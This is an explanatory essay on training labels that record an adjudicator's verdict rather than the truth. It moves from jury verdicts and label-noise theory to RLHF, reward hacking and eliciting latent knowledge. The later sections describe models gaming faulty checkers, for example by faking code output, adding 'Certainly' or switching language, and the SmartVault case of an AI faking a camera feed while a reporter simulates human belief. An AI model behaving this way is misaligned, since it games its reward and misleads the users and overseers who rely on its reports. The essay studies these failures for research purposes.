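# When training labels record what an adjudicator accepted rather than what was true

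## Verdicts, ratings and the truth they stand for

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a model learns from examples that come with answers. Each example pairs a record, the information the model receives, with a label, the answer it should give. An email filter might learn from a hundred thousand messages, each labelled "spam" or "not spam". During training, the model predicts a message's label, and a program measures the error and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its next prediction on a similar message is closer to the label. After enough rounds, the model can predict labels for messages that nobody has labelled.

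This procedure checks the model's output only against the labels. If the people who sorted the email marked every newsletter as spam, the model learns to call newsletters spam and scores well for doing so. Engineers still often call such labels "ground truth". In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) object that a label is a measurement made by a person, and that its errors have causes researchers can study.

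The objection is especially strong when the labels are decisions. Researchers train models on court judgments and tribunal rulings, and companies train chatbots on human ratings of their answers. In each case an adjudicator, whether a judge, a jury, a tribunal or a human rater, accepted or rejected a claim. The label records what the adjudicator accepted, which can differ from what was true.

### An invented robbery

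A masked man robs a petrol station with a knife. Two days later, the police arrest Cole, a nineteen-year-old who lives nearby. After seven hours of questioning, Cole signs a confession, which he later withdraws. The clerk cannot pick anyone out of a line-up, and the police never find the knife or the money. The case goes to a jury.

The truth, T, is 1 if Cole robbed the petrol station and 0 if he did not. The verdict, V, is 1 if the jury convicts him and 0 if it acquits him. The record, x, is the information about the case that a model receives, which might include the text of the confession, the length of the interview and the result of the line-up. It usually contains less than the jury had, since a transcript leaves out how a witness looked and sounded.

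T and V can combine in four ways:

| | Cole did it (T = 1) | Someone else did it (T = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **The jury convicts (V = 1)** | Correct conviction | False conviction |
| **The jury acquits (V = 0)** | A robber goes free | Correct acquittal |

A training file built from court data records x and V for each case but not T, so correct and false convictions both appear as 1.

Suppose the file holds ten thousand robbery cases, and juries convicted in most of the cases with a confession. The model will learn to raise its prediction whenever x contains one. It may have learned something about who commits robberies, because robbers confess more often than innocent suspects do, or something about jurors, because they believe confessions whoever makes them. Both are probably true to some degree, but we can't tell from x and V alone how much each contributes.

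Chew and colleagues offer a way to sort the errors that can separate V from T. They write a label as the true value plus an error, and split the error into three parts:

label = true value + difficulty of the item + tendency of the annotator + circumstances of the moment

An annotator is someone who assigns labels, in this case the jury. If the jurors hurried because it was Friday afternoon, the error comes from the moment, and the same jurors might have decided differently on Monday. If they were unusually trusting of the police, the error comes from the annotator, and another jury might have acquitted. If Cole's confession is false but full of convincing detail, the error comes from the item, and a second jury would quite likely repeat it. Chew and colleagues note that much of the research on wrong labels has treated the errors as random or uniform. An error caused by the contents of the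 record is neither, and the model learns from that same record.

### What a conviction, a plea and an acquittal record

When a jury convicts, it finds that the evidence the judge admitted proved guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. That standard tolerates some error because it does not demand certainty, and the data do not record whatever doubt remained. In the House of Lords' decision in *In re B (Children)* (2008), a British child-protection case, Lord Hoffmann called the law "a binary system in which the only values are 0 and 1". If the court is left in doubt about a fact, the side that had to prove it loses, and the court treats the fact as not having happened. A jury that thinks the defendant probably did it, but is not sure, should therefore return the same 0 as a jury that thinks him innocent.

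Most American convictions involve no jury. In fiscal year 2025, guilty pleas made up 65,099 of the 66,662 federal cases in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guilty Pleas and Trials by Type of Crime*, or 97.7%. The share was 99.7% for immigration offences, 94.6% for robbery and 74.8% for murder.

State courts handle far more felonies than federal courts do, but the national figures for them are older and rougher. Rosenmerkel, Durose and Farole (2009), in *Felony Sentences in State Courts, 2006*, estimated that 94% of people sentenced for a felony in state courts had pleaded guilty, while juries had convicted 4% and judges sitting alone 2%. For robbery the plea share was 89%. The type of conviction was known for only 56% of the felons. A later American Bar Association task force report put the plea share in state courts at roughly 95%, according to the Reason magazine article *Rampant Plea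 Bargaining Is a Raw Deal for Defendants*. Consistent with these figures, Hannaford-Agor and Moffett (2024), in *Volume and Frequency of Jury Trials in State Courts*, report that about 2% of all state felony cases, including those without a conviction, end in a jury trial.

In a guilty plea, the defendant admits the charge and gives up the trial. A federal judge must check that the plea is voluntary and has some factual basis, but nobody cross-examines the clerk and no jury weighs the confession. The plea is often part of a bargain in which the prosecutor offers a lighter sentence or a lesser charge. Cole might plead guilty to theft, and even if he was the man with the knife, the conviction on file would not accurately describe what happened.

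Among state robbery defendants who went to prison, Rosenmerkel and colleagues report an average term of 161 months after a trial and 76 months after a plea. The cases that reach trial are probably more serious on average, so the plea itself explains only part of the gap. Suppose, though, that Cole's lawyer tells him to expect those terms. If he cares only about his expected months in prison, he should plead guilty whenever he puts his chance of conviction at trial above 76/161, or about 47%. Whether he robbed the petrol station affects this calculation only through the evidence against him. Real defendants also consider other things, such as bail, family and a bad conscience. But although the judge who accepts the plea is formally the adjudicator, the 1 in the file may in substance record Cole's forecast of what a jury would believe.

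Acquittals need the same care, because an acquittal proves that a reasonable doubt existed, not that the defendant was innocent, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *United States v. Watts* (1997). In *Dowling v. United States* (1990), a bank-robbery case, the defendant had already been acquitted of charges over an intrusion that took place at a witness's house about two weeks after the robbery. The Court still let prosecutors use evidence of the intrusion at the robbery trial, because there they had to show that Dowling was the intruder only to a lower standard than proof beyond a reasonable doubt. A label of 0 for the intrusion trial therefore reflects the standard of proof as much as what happened at the house.

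Acquittals are also very rare. Federal district courts closed the cases of 82,042 defendants in the year to September 2025, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Criminal Defendants Disposed of, by Type of Disposition and Offense*. Judges and juries acquitted 192 of them. Another 5,336 had their charges dismissed, which can happen because a witness disappears, the defendant makes a deal in another case, or the prosecutor reconsiders. If a researcher labels every defendant without a conviction 0, more than 96% of the defendants with that label never had a ruling on the facts.

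The same table, which groups offences differently from the Sentencing Commission's, lists 357 robbery defendants. Of these, 325 pleaded guilty and 21 had their charges dismissed. Juries convicted ten, and a judge acquitted one. A model trained on those outcomes would have eleven examples of an adjudicator deciding a contested case, and no examples of robberies that nobody solved or that prosecutors declined to charge.

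### How a rating becomes a verdict

Chatbots also learn from decisions, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a language model, a system that has learned to produce text by predicting what comes next in a very large body of writing. Training then has four steps.

1. **Outputs.** The language model writes two or more answers to the same prompt.
2. **Human ratings.** A person reads the answers and picks the better one, or gives each a score.
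3. **Reward model.** Developers train a second model to predict the ratings. This is ordinary supervised learning: the prompt and the answer form the record, and the rating is the label. The finished reward model takes any prompt and answer and returns a single number, the reward.
4. **Optimisation.** The language model writes many new answers and the reward model scores them. A training algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, because otherwise the training can end in strange text that happens to score well.

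For step 3, a common formula turns two rewards into a prediction about the rater. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), then

chance that the rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When two answers have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. A lead of one point raises the chance for the higher-reward answer to about 73%. Training sets the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula uses the raters' choices but not whether the answers were correct.

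Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether her lease allows her to leave early, and the chatbot replies that clause 14 allows it. The record x is the question and the reply. T is 1 if the lease does allow it. The rating is a verdict on the claim that the answer is right, and V is 1 if the rater accepts the answer. A rater with three minutes and no legal training is somewhat like Cole's jury, but with less evidence and no opposing lawyer. The same four combinations of T and V are possible.

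The match is not perfect, because raters also judge tone, length and usefulness, and on some of those points there may be no truth apart from the rater's own view. Chew and colleagues allow for this in a second version of their model, meant for tasks such as judging hate speech or sentiment, in which the true label can differ from one annotator to the next. The gap between V and T concerns the factual part of a rating, such as whether clause 14 lets the tenant leave early. Some training signals don't come from a person's opinion at all. When a chatbot writes code, developers can run it and use the test result as the label, which brings V much closer to T.

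A model that predicts the verdict in Cole's case works from a record that other people wrote. In step 4, the language model trained with RLHF writes the record itself, and training pushes it towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Those are correct answers if the reward model has learned to recognise correctness, but if it has learned which answers raters accept, training favours acceptable answers whether or not they are correct.

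### Learning the truth or learning the adjudicator

Sometimes a user wants to predict the verdict itself. A lawyer advising Cole on a plea offer needs to know what a jury is likely to do, so a model that predicts juries well, including their errors, is the right tool. Problems arise when someone reads the same output as a statement about T, such as the chance that Cole is guilty or that the tenant's answer is correct.

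The question is when a model trained on V learns T and when it learns what the adjudicator accepts. The usual test of a model does little to answer this. Developers set aside some of the labelled cases, have the model predict their labels, and count how often the predictions match V. Suppose Cole's confession was false, the jury believed it, and his case is among those set aside. The developers would mark a model wrong if it had learned to recognise false confessions and predicted 0, and right if it had learned what juries believe and predicted 1.

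## When errors in verdicts mislead a model, and when they cancel out

With enough data, a model trained on verdicts can learn how likely the adjudicator is to accept a claim with a given record. In symbols this is P(V = 1 | x), the chance that V is 1 among cases with record x, or q(x) for short. How closely q tracks the truth depends on three other quantities. For robbery trials like Cole's, they are:

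- p(x), or P(T = 1 | x), the share of defendants with record x who are guilty;
- s(x), the true-acceptance rate, which is the chance that a jury convicts a guilty defendant with record x;
- f(x), the false-acceptance rate, which is the chance that a jury convicts an innocent defendant with record x.

Every conviction is either correct or false. The chance that a defendant is guilty and the jury convicts is p(x) × s(x), and the chance that a defendant is innocent and the jury convicts anyway is [1 − p(x)] × f(x). Adding the two gives

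P(V = 1 | x) = p(x)s(x) + [1 − p(x)]f(x) = f(x) + p(x)[s(x) − f(x)]

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) bases its analysis on the same formula in different notation. If every defendant with record x is innocent, juries still convict a share f of them. As the guilty share rises from 0 to 1, the conviction rate rises in a straight line from f to s.

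### When the error rates are the same in every case

Suppose juries convict 90% of guilty defendants and 20% of innocent ones, whatever the file contains. Then q = 0.20 + 0.70p. A record with p = 0.50 gives q = 0.55, and a record with p = 0.80 gives q = 0.76. Since a higher p always produces a higher q, a model trained on these verdicts puts the defendants in the right order of likely guilt, although it never saw T. Its numbers are wrong as chances of guilt, but anyone who knows s and f can convert them by turning the formula round:

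p = (q − f) / (s − f)

For the record with q = 0.76, this gives 0.56/0.70, or 0.80 again.

Epidemiologists call this correction the Rogan-Gladen estimator and have used it since 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate study, the test was positive for 94.1% of infected people and negative for 96.9% of uninfected people. The corrected estimate of HIV prevalence is 2.4%. Few of the participants had HIV, so even a false-acceptance rate of 3.1% would account for more than half of the positive results. The estimate is very uncertain, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, partly because the separate study included only 32 uninfected people.

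The correction fails when s equals f, because it divides by zero. If a jury convicts guilty and innocent defendants at the same rate, its verdicts provide no information about guilt. If s is below f, the ranking is reversed.

Even when a model ranks defendants correctly, a 50% cut-off on q may not match a 50% cut-off on p. With s = 0.90 and f = 0.20, q passes 50% when p is only about 43%, so a user who assumes that anyone more likely than not to be convicted is also more likely than not to be guilty will misjudge defendants whose p is between about 43% and 50%. If juries made both kinds of error at the same rate, say with s = 0.90 and f = 0.10, q and p would pass 50% together.

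### When the errors depend on the record

Juries probably don't err at the same rate in every case. In one invented robbery case, A, the defendant confessed, and juries believe most confessions, including false ones. In another, B, the defendant didn't confess, but the other evidence is stronger than in A.

| | Chance of guilt, p | True-acceptance rate, s | False-acceptance rate, f | Chance of conviction, q |
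|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Case A (confession)** | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.908 |
| **Case B (no confession)** | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.6875 |

For case A, q = 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.18 = 0.908. For case B, q = 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.65 = 0.6875. A model that predicts juries perfectly ranks A well above B, even though the defendant in B is more likely to be guilty. Most of A's score comes from f, because juries would convict 80% of defendants with files like A's even if all of them were innocent.

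Correcting with average error rates makes this worse. Suppose a court sees equal numbers of cases like A and B. Across both kinds, juries convict about 91% of the guilty and 57% of the innocent. If a researcher uses those rates in the correction, the estimated probability of guilt is 100% in case A and 35% in case B. These average 67.5%, exactly the true share of guilty defendants, so a check on the total would not reveal the errors.

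In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found the same failure in real data. The adjudicators were AI models marking other models' answers to exam questions, and an answer key supplied the truth. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw marks from two AI judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Both judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for Qwen than for Gemma. For the judge Mistral Large, s − f was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with a shared pair of error rates, Gemma's apparent deficit grew to 33.0 and 21.8 points.

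Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident wrong result, but left a margin of uncertainty too wide to be useful. For Mistral Large, it ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. The correction divides by s − f, so when s − f is close to zero, small mistakes in the error rates cause large mistakes in the result. A different method, which relies more on the answers with known marks, got the direction right but put Gemma's lead at roughly 14 points.

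### Random, class-dependent and case-dependent errors

Researchers who study wrong labels, which they usually call "label noise", sort the errors by what they depend on. The table translates their main categories into jury terms. It assumes that s is greater than f for every record.

| Kind of error | What it means for juries | What survives in the verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Random | One error rate for all defendants, guilty or innocent | The ranking and the 50% cut-off |
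| Class-dependent | One error rate for the guilty and another for the innocent | The ranking |
| Case-dependent, equal in both directions | The error rate varies with the record, but is the same for guilty and innocent defendants with that record | The 50% cut-off |
| Case-dependent, unequal | The error rate varies with both the record and guilt | In general, neither |

The third row is the least intuitive. Suppose the evidence in one case is so confusing that juries err 40% of the time in either direction, and the chance of guilt is 0.90. Then q = 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.58. In a simpler case with 5% errors and a 0.70 chance of guilt, q = 0.68. The model ranks the two cases in the wrong order but correctly puts both above 50%. Menon and colleagues prove that errors like these never move a case across the 50% cut-off, but that this is not guaranteed for any other cut-off.

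*Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) traces the random model to Angluin and Laird (1988) and lists many methods that handle class-dependent errors. A common one relies on "anchor points", records for which the truth is certain. If every defendant filmed robbing a shop without a mask is guilty, the acquittal rate in those cases shows how often juries acquit the guilty. That rate applies to other cases only if juries acquit the guilty equally often in all of them. When errors depend on the record, the filmed robberies provide no information about how often juries acquit guilty defendants who confessed.

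Real labels often fall into this harder category. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, reports that a statistical test on Clothing1M, a widely used collection of clothing photographs, found that its label errors depended on the image. Many of the correction methods in the survey assume that errors do not depend on the image.

Some case-dependent errors do little harm. Menon and colleagues show that the ranking of cases stays the same if adjudicators err most where the truth is most uncertain and less as the evidence becomes clearer in either direction, provided the difference between the two error rates also meets a technical condition. They tested this with handwritten sixes and sevens, mislabelling more of the digits that were easy to confuse. With about 30% of the training labels wrong, two simple methods classified roughly 94% and 96% of new digits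 correctly. With 45% wrong, the figures fell to 69% and 81%.

Juries may err like this in many ordinary trials, where the evidence is balanced and the verdict could go either way. Detailed false confessions are an exception, because they make the evidence against innocent people look conclusive, and juries convict many of them.

### Why more verdicts do not reveal the fault

In cases like A, juries convict 90.8% of the time. That figure is compatible with very different facts about confessions:

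| Possible world | p | s | f | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many confessions are false, and juries believe most of them | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.908 |
| Nearly all confessions are true, and juries rarely err | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.908 |
| Nearly all confessions are false, and juries believe most of them | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.908 |

Ten million verdicts would pin down the 90.8% more precisely than ten thousand, but all three worlds would fit them equally well.

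Im and Grigas prove this by constructing two worlds that produce identical labels, where ρ is an upper limit on the sum of the two error rates. For ρ = 0.4, in the first world, 62.5% of the claims with a given record are true, and the adjudicator rejects a fifth of the true ones and accepts no false ones. In the second, only 37.5% are true, and the adjudicator accepts all of those and a fifth of the false ones. Both adjudicators accept half of the claims. The best guess about such a claim is "true" in the first world and "false" in the second, so a learner that has only the labels can only guess at random.

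So for every learning method, there is some situation where its expected error rate stays at least ρ/16 above the best achievable, however many labels it has. With ρ = 0.4, that is 2.5 percentage points. This small, worst-case bound shows that the gap can't always be closed, not that it is usually large. Im and Grigas also prove that with enough data, ordinary training has an error rate at most 3ρ above the best achievable. More sophisticated methods can therefore improve on it by no more than a constant factor in the worst case, unless they use information or assumptions beyond the labels.

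Constant error rates can leave a similar problem if nobody knows what they are. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) covers this case. Suppose juries convict in 60% of the cases with one record and 76% of the cases with another. If they convict 90% of guilty defendants (s = 0.90) and 20% of innocent ones (f = 0.20), the chances of guilt are 57% and 80%. If s = 0.80 and f = 0.50, the chances are 33% and 87%. The order is the same, but defendants in the first group are probably guilty under the first pair of rates and probably innocent under the second.

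As in Cole's case, a test on more verdicts from the same juries can favour the worse model. Suppose half of the test cases are like A and half are like B, and developers score each prediction by its squared distance from the verdict, so lower is better. A model that outputs q averages 0.149, while one that outputs the true chance of guilt, p, averages 0.199, so the developers would reject the second model. Such a test also cannot distinguish an honest reporter, which answers with what it believes, from a human simulator, which answers with what a human judge would believe, when the two give the same answer.

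Vasquez (2026), in *Evaluation Sovereignty in Metadata-Driven Classification*, measured how much testing a model on labels from the same source as its training labels can inflate its score. Vasquez trained models to assign subject categories to research records held by the U.S. Department of Energy, using the labels already in the database. F1 scores run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of assigned labels that are right with the share of right labels that the model finds. For broad categories, the models scored about 0.64 on further labels from the database, but about 0.37 on 1,000 records that Vasquez had checked by hand. The score for detailed keywords fell further, from 0.54 to 0.03, but the scoring rule also became stricter, so the size of that drop is hard to interpret. Vasquez checked the records alone, and some of the disagreement may come from Vasquez's own errors.

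More capable models may benefit most from such tests. *The Achilles' Heel of AI* (Cook and Klawa, 2025) summarises a 2021 study by Northcutt and colleagues that found errors in an average of more than 3% of the labels in standard test sets. Large models often appeared more accurate than small ones on these test sets because they had learned to reproduce systematic labelling mistakes.

### What can break the tie

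The most direct remedy is to find cases where the truth is known by other means. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) sets out the procedure for AI judges. People and the AI judge mark the same answers, and the people's marks are treated as the truth. Comparing the two sets of marks gives estimates of s and f. For robbery trials, researchers would need cases where later evidence settled whether the defendant was guilty.

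Those cases must also resemble the ones to which researchers apply the correction. If some of them include confessions, researchers can estimate s = 0.98 and f = 0.80 for that group and recover p = 0.60 for case A. Small errors in f change this result substantially. An estimate of 0.85 instead of 0.80 gives a 45% chance of guilt, and an estimate of 0.75 gives 69%. The hardest part may be finding a large enough, representative sample of innocent people who confessed.

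Other kinds of information can substitute for known truth, but using them requires assumptions. Several separate verdicts on the same case can help, and *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) puts the minimum at three for a yes-or-no label under its model. *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) instead assumes that the truth helps to cause the record. For example, if robbers and innocent suspects give different kinds of statements, the statements might form two recognisable groups even without the verdicts. The method improved accuracy on real and artificial data, but the paper does not prove when such an assumption is sufficient, leaving that to future work.

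### What a model can learn from many adjudicators

A model trained on the verdicts of fallible adjudicators can arguably do better than any of them. Suppose that every defendant with a certain record is guilty, but each jury convicts only 70% of the time, because some juries are tired and others are suspicious of the police. A model trained on many such trials predicts conviction with a probability of 0.70. If its user treats every prediction above 50% as "guilty", the result is in effect a majority vote across the juries. It is right every time, while each jury was right 70% of the time.

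*Transcendence* (2024) demonstrates this in chess. The researchers trained models to predict the next move in games between people, using only players below a chosen skill level. A trained model assigns a probability to each possible move, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely one. The models could outperform the best player in their training data at low temperature, where they nearly always played the most likely move, but they did not at higher temperatures. The paper also proves that a model can surpass a single expert if the expert's mistakes are uniformly random. Chess suits the experiment because winning a game measures skill regardless of what the training players thought of the moves.

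A majority vote removes errors on which adjudicators differ. In Chew and colleagues' terms for labelling errors, these come from the moment or the annotator, and a large set of trials averages over both, but errors that come from the item remain. Suppose every defendant with another record is innocent but signed a convincing confession, and juries convict 80% of them. The model's user turns a prediction of 0.80 into "guilty" and is wrong every time, whereas the juries acquitted a fifth of the defendants.

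How much a model gains from many adjudicators therefore depends on how much their mistakes overlap. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies on automated checking of AI answers, cites one in which nine leading AI judges made such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent votes. Juries are made up of different people, so their mistakes may overlap less, but they hear the same kinds of evidence under the same rules.

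### Predicting the adjudicator and trying to win

So far the model has made predictions about records it did not influence. A chatbot trained with RLHF writes the record itself, so an error has different consequences.

Suppose raters accept a correct but plain answer about a lease 85% of the time and a wrong but polished one 90% of the time. A model that predicts acceptance perfectly scores the wrong answer only 5 points above the correct one. If a chatbot starts by giving each answer half the time, 50% of its answers are correct and raters accept 87.5%. Training it to maximise acceptance makes it give the polished answer every time, which raises acceptance to 90% and reduces the share of correct answers to zero.

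The raters in this example need not be careless. They might accept 97% of answers that are correct and polished and only 40% of those that are wrong and plain, and favour correct answers within each style. A chatbot that can write a correct and polished answer does best by writing it. The danger is in questions where it can't find the correct answer, or where the correct answer is that the lease is ambiguous and the tenant should ask a lawyer.

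When error rates are constant, optimisation is much safer. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse a common training method in which a model writes several answers to one question, a checker accepts or rejects each, and the training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. If b is the share of wrong answers, it changes over time at the rate

db/dt = −η × (s − f)/σ × b²(1 − b)²

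where η is the speed of learning and σ is the spread of the scores within the group. Both are positive, so the direction depends only on s − f. If s is greater than f, wrong answers gradually disappear, however noisy the checker is. If s is smaller than f, they take over. Rad and colleagues call the first outcome "rate, not fate", since errors slow the learning without changing where it ends.

Their experiments with Python programming tasks showed the same switch from learning to unlearning as s − f passed zero. In practice, though, training stops at some point, and Gupta and Joshi report that models trained with s − f at 0.3 scored between 14.6 and 16.0, compared with 20.8 for training with a perfect checker. They also describe an experiment in which one model reached 72% on a mathematics test even though the scores on 40% of its training questions were reversed. It reached 76% without errors.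 Another model collapsed when 30% were reversed.

Optimisation has very different effects when the checker's errors depend on the answer. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums with several decimal numbers. With a perfect checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. They then added faults to the checker and tracked both the score it gave and the true accuracy.

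Random errors delayed learning, as Rad and colleagues predict. Faults that made the checker reject correct answers also delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid whatever caused the rejection. When the checker rejected everything in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese. Another kept answering in English but added repetitive words that made the language detector misidentify the language.

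Faults that made the checker accept wrong answers were more damaging. When it accepted any answer close enough to the right one, the false-acceptance rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 training steps, and true accuracy stopped improving. When it accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to start with that word, and their accuracy levelled off below what they reached with a perfect checker. When the word was "python", they began to write imitation computer code with made-up results. Gupta and Joshi report that the "python" run ended with 0.6% of answers correct, against 85.6% with a perfect checker.

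Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by two properties of the feature that gets answers accepted: how often the model already produces it, and whether answers that contain it tend to be right or wrong. A common feature that goes with wrong answers leads to collapse, while a rare one tends to die out before the model can exploit it. The checker's initial error rate is a poor guide to the outcome. When the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer instead of both, the range of wrong answers it accepted was halved, yet accuracy ended up lower.

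Checking some answers against the known truth helps here too. Using a perfect checker on one training step in ten was enough to rescue most of the runs that had levelled off, but preventing a collapse required using it on one step in two. In most cases the models kept the feature that got answers accepted and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

These tasks were simple and the researchers designed the faults themselves, whereas human raters are less predictable than a search for the word "python". Faults that arise naturally can also be harmless. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, incomplete software tests inflated a model's training score by about 8 points but had almost no effect on its accuracy elsewhere. But they also cite an AI judge whose false-acceptance rate rose from 32% to 83% as the models it judged became more capable. So developers who measure s and f before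 training can't assume that the rates will be the same afterwards.

People can also turn a prediction into a target without training anything. Suppose a police force uses the model of jury verdicts to decide how to investigate robberies. It sees that confessions raise the chance of conviction, and starts questioning suspects for longer. More innocent people confess, and the share of guilty defendants in cases like A falls from 60% to 40%. The conviction rate in those cases falls only from 90.8% to 87.2%, and the model, retrained on the new verdicts, still predicts a higher chance of conviction when a suspect has confessed.

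## Whether a model reports what it knows or what its judges would believe

A model that predicts verdicts may contain more information than its predictions reveal. In predicting that a jury will believe Cole's confession, a capable model might compare the confession with the other evidence and detect that it is false. Developers could then try to get the model to also say whether Cole robbed the petrol station. But if they train it to do this, people have to grade its answers, and those people may believe the confession too.

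*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave this problem its name, usually shortened to ELK. The aim is to make a model report facts that its internal computations reflect but that people can't check for themselves.

### A diamond that only looks safe

Their example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery in which an AI system guards a diamond. Its predictor takes the camera's current view and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system then looks for actions whose predicted video people would approve. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a false picture of it on its pedestal. People would approve that plan, but to predict the false picture correctly, the predictor must have taken the tampering into account.

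Developers could add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal computations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They would train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it also gets the hard ones right. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters this training could produce. The direct translator, an honest reporter, says what the predictor's computations imply about the diamond. The human simulator works out what a person who saw the video and the actions would conclude, and gives that answer.

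| What happens | Honest reporter | Human simulator | Person's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes it in full view of the camera | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | Stolen | Safe | Safe |

If the training cases all resemble the first two rows, both reporters score perfectly. But if even one resembles the third, the person's mistaken label lowers the honest reporter's score, and the human simulator does better. Christiano and colleagues write that avoiding this in some sense "requires zero systematic error."

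They still consider labelling errors the more manageable problem. Developers could penalise only answers that a person is confident are wrong, or train a second AI to point out how the person might be mistaken. Training that needs few examples can also tolerate some errors. If 10,000 examples are enough to teach the honest reporter, training could work with an error rate well below 1 in 10,000, though that is a very demanding standard for a jury.

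The harder problem, in their view, remains even when every label is correct. Training then selects between two reporters with the same score, and the result depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to produce some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. There are plausible arguments for each outcome. The predictor has already inferred what happened, so translating its conclusions may be the easiest way to answer. But a very large predictor might represent the world in unfamiliar terms, such as what occupies each point in space, and translating that into human concepts could be more complicated than imitating a person.

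Christiano and colleagues look for training methods that work even in the worst case. One researcher proposes a method, and another tries to describe a plausible world in which it fails. A counterexample shows that the method can produce a human simulator, but not how often it would.

### The impossibility theorem, step by step

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem mathematically using causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each point in a diagram stands for a fact about the world, an agent's decision, or the score the agent receives. An arrow from a fact to a decision means that the agent sees that fact before it decides.

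In their main example, an AI system answers questions about the weather. It receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, but nobody measures sunshine. Sunshine influences the measurements, which influence the answer:

sunshine (Y) → measurements (M) → answer (D) → score (U)

The developers can check an answer about rainfall against M, so the score can depend on M. They have no record of the sunshine to grade an answer against, so no arrow runs directly from Y to U. Sunshine is latent for them, as Cole's guilt is for the jury.

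Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it gives the value the agent considers most likely. For example, a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will occasionally make an honest call that is wrong.

They then define a robustly capable agent as one that chooses the best-scoring way of answering under every change in its environment. Suppose the agent learns that the wind gauge has jammed and always shows no wind. If its score depends on the actual wind, a robustly capable agent stops relying on the gauge and infers the wind from the other measurements. Richens and Everitt had earlier shown that, under certain conditions, an agent this capable must have learned how its environment works. Friedl and colleagues use this result to prove that if the agent's observations are also enough to settle a question, its honest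 answers are the true ones. Rewarding true answers would then reward honesty.

In practice, an evaluator E is the adjudicator. The agent scores 1 if its answer matches E's best guess about what is true and 0 otherwise, so training rewards agreement with E's verdict.

The first theorem covers evaluators who make "learnable mistakes", meaning that for some question and some observations,

most likely value of E ≠ most likely value of Y

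If an agent earns the point only by matching the evaluator's answer, E, its best policy is to predict E, so every robustly capable agent gives that answer.

The confession cases from the invented robbery court show how strong this condition is. In case A, guilt and conviction were both more likely than not, so an agent that gives a single best guess says "guilty" whether it predicts the facts or the jury's verdict. After longer police questioning cut the guilty share to 40%, a defendant was more likely to be innocent, but the jury was still more likely to convict, so an agent scored on verdicts has to say "guilty".

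The second theorem, the impossibility result, assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes during training. The argument has five steps.

1. Consider two goals, giving the most likely true answer and matching the evaluator.
2. Since the evaluator is always right in training, the same answers achieve both goals there.
3. An agent that pursues the second goal everywhere, with full capability, therefore gets a perfect training score.
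4. Outside training, there is at least one situation in which the evaluator errs. In that situation, this agent gives the evaluator's wrong answer.
5. If the training method might produce any agent that is robustly capable in training, it might produce this one.

Feedback on an agent's behaviour therefore can't guarantee honesty, even if all the feedback is correct.

### How much the theorem rules out

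The theorem would hold whether human simulators emerged from nearly every training run or from one in a million, so it gives no probability that training will produce one.

The argument depends mostly on step 5. Friedl and colleagues call a training method "indifferent" between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could output either. Once a developer grants that their method is indifferent between an honest reporter and a human simulator, it follows almost immediately that the method could produce the simulator. But real training methods don't pick at random among all the models that fit their data, and if developers could show that theirs favoured honest reporters, the theorem would no longer apply. Nobody can yet show this in general, so the theorem is probably best read as stating what developers would have to prove.

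Other assumptions make the setting simpler than a real one. The agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, so the translation problem that worried Christiano and colleagues does not arise. The agent's answers affect only its score. The evaluator reasons from a correct model of the world and errs only for lack of information, an assumption Friedl and colleagues call overly optimistic. They add that honesty may still be the best policy when the agent cannot predict the evaluator's mistakes, which fits the earlier result that purely random errors preserve the 50% cut-off.

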